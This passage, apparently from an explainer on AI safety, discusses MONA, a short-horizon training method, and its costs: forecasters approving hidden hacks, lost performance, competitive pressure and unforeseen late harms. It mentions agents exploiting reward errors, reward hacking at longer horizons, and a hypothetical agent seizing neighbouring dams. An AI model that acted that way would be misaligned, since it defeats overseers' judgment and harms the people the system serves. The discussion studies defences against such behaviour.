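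Better forecasters can create new problems. Farquhar and colleagues imagine an overseer who uses a prediction market in the loan task. Traders might notice the hidden clues to nationality and correctly predict a high reward without explaining why. The overseer would then approve a hack without understanding it.

Still, a forecasting error probably does less damage under MONA than the same error in an ordinary reward. An agent that optimises over many steps has a reason to search for plans that exploit the error, whereas a MONA agent gains only from actions that each look good to the overseer. This protection depends on keeping each step small enough that no single action can cause unacceptable harm.

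### Lost performance

AlphaGo's move 37 in its second game against Lee Sedol looked like a mistake to top players but turned out to be brilliant. An overseer would probably have disapproved of it. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that MONA would make such moves difficult or impossible to learn. They consider this an acceptable tradeoff when the reward is imperfect, because people may be unable to tell whether a baffling strategy is brilliant or exploits a flaw. They didn't recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025, whose risks they considered limited.

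Developers can compromise by letting the agent optimise over several steps. In Camera Dropbox, a somewhat longer horizon helped when approval was noisy, but too long a horizon led to hacking. Performance doesn't always improve as the horizon lengthens. Farquhar and colleagues constructed a small problem in which an agent that looks one step ahead scores 91 and one that looks two steps ahead scores −91.

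Commercial pressure may make even a modest loss of performance hard to accept. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* predicts demand for agents that can run factories, companies and scientific projects. Short-horizon agents could do parts of this work, including drafting long-term plans for people to carry out, but competitors might hand more of the work to AI to gain an advantage. In *The loss of control of AI*, Cohen (2026) says that myopia, like pessimism and imitating humans, appears to unavoidably reduce capability, and concludes that preventing a race to the bottom will probably require international coordination.

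### Late harms

An agent that ignores the distant future has no reason to protect it. With a seven-day horizon, the reservoir agent wouldn't spend 10 days taking over its neighbours' dams, but it would never flush out silt either. It might also hold back water to delay an overflow from today until day eight.

Under MONA, the overseer can correct this by approving of flushing. But if the overseer hasn't thought of silt, training won't reveal the mistake, because MONA excludes late results. An ordinary agent whose reward included storage capacity could learn about silting from a long enough simulation. Short horizons are therefore a poor choice when the main danger is a slow side effect that nobody expects. They are most useful when the main danger is the agent's own long-term plans and people can foresee the other late harms.

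This case for truncation concerns which agents are safe to build and doesn't imply that late effects matter less. Cohen and colleagues want to restrict long-term planners because they take the risk of human extinction seriously. An engineer could give full weight to people living 500 years from now and still build an agent that ignores them, in order to protect them. If somebody found a reliable way to make long-term planners safe, this reason for a short horizon would no longer apply, but a pure time preference would still be a reason to discount late effects.

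The argument also gives people no reason to plan less far ahead themselves. For example, a water authority could have an agent that looks a week ahead run the gates, while the authority uses its own 50-year forecast to decide when the agent must flush out the silt.
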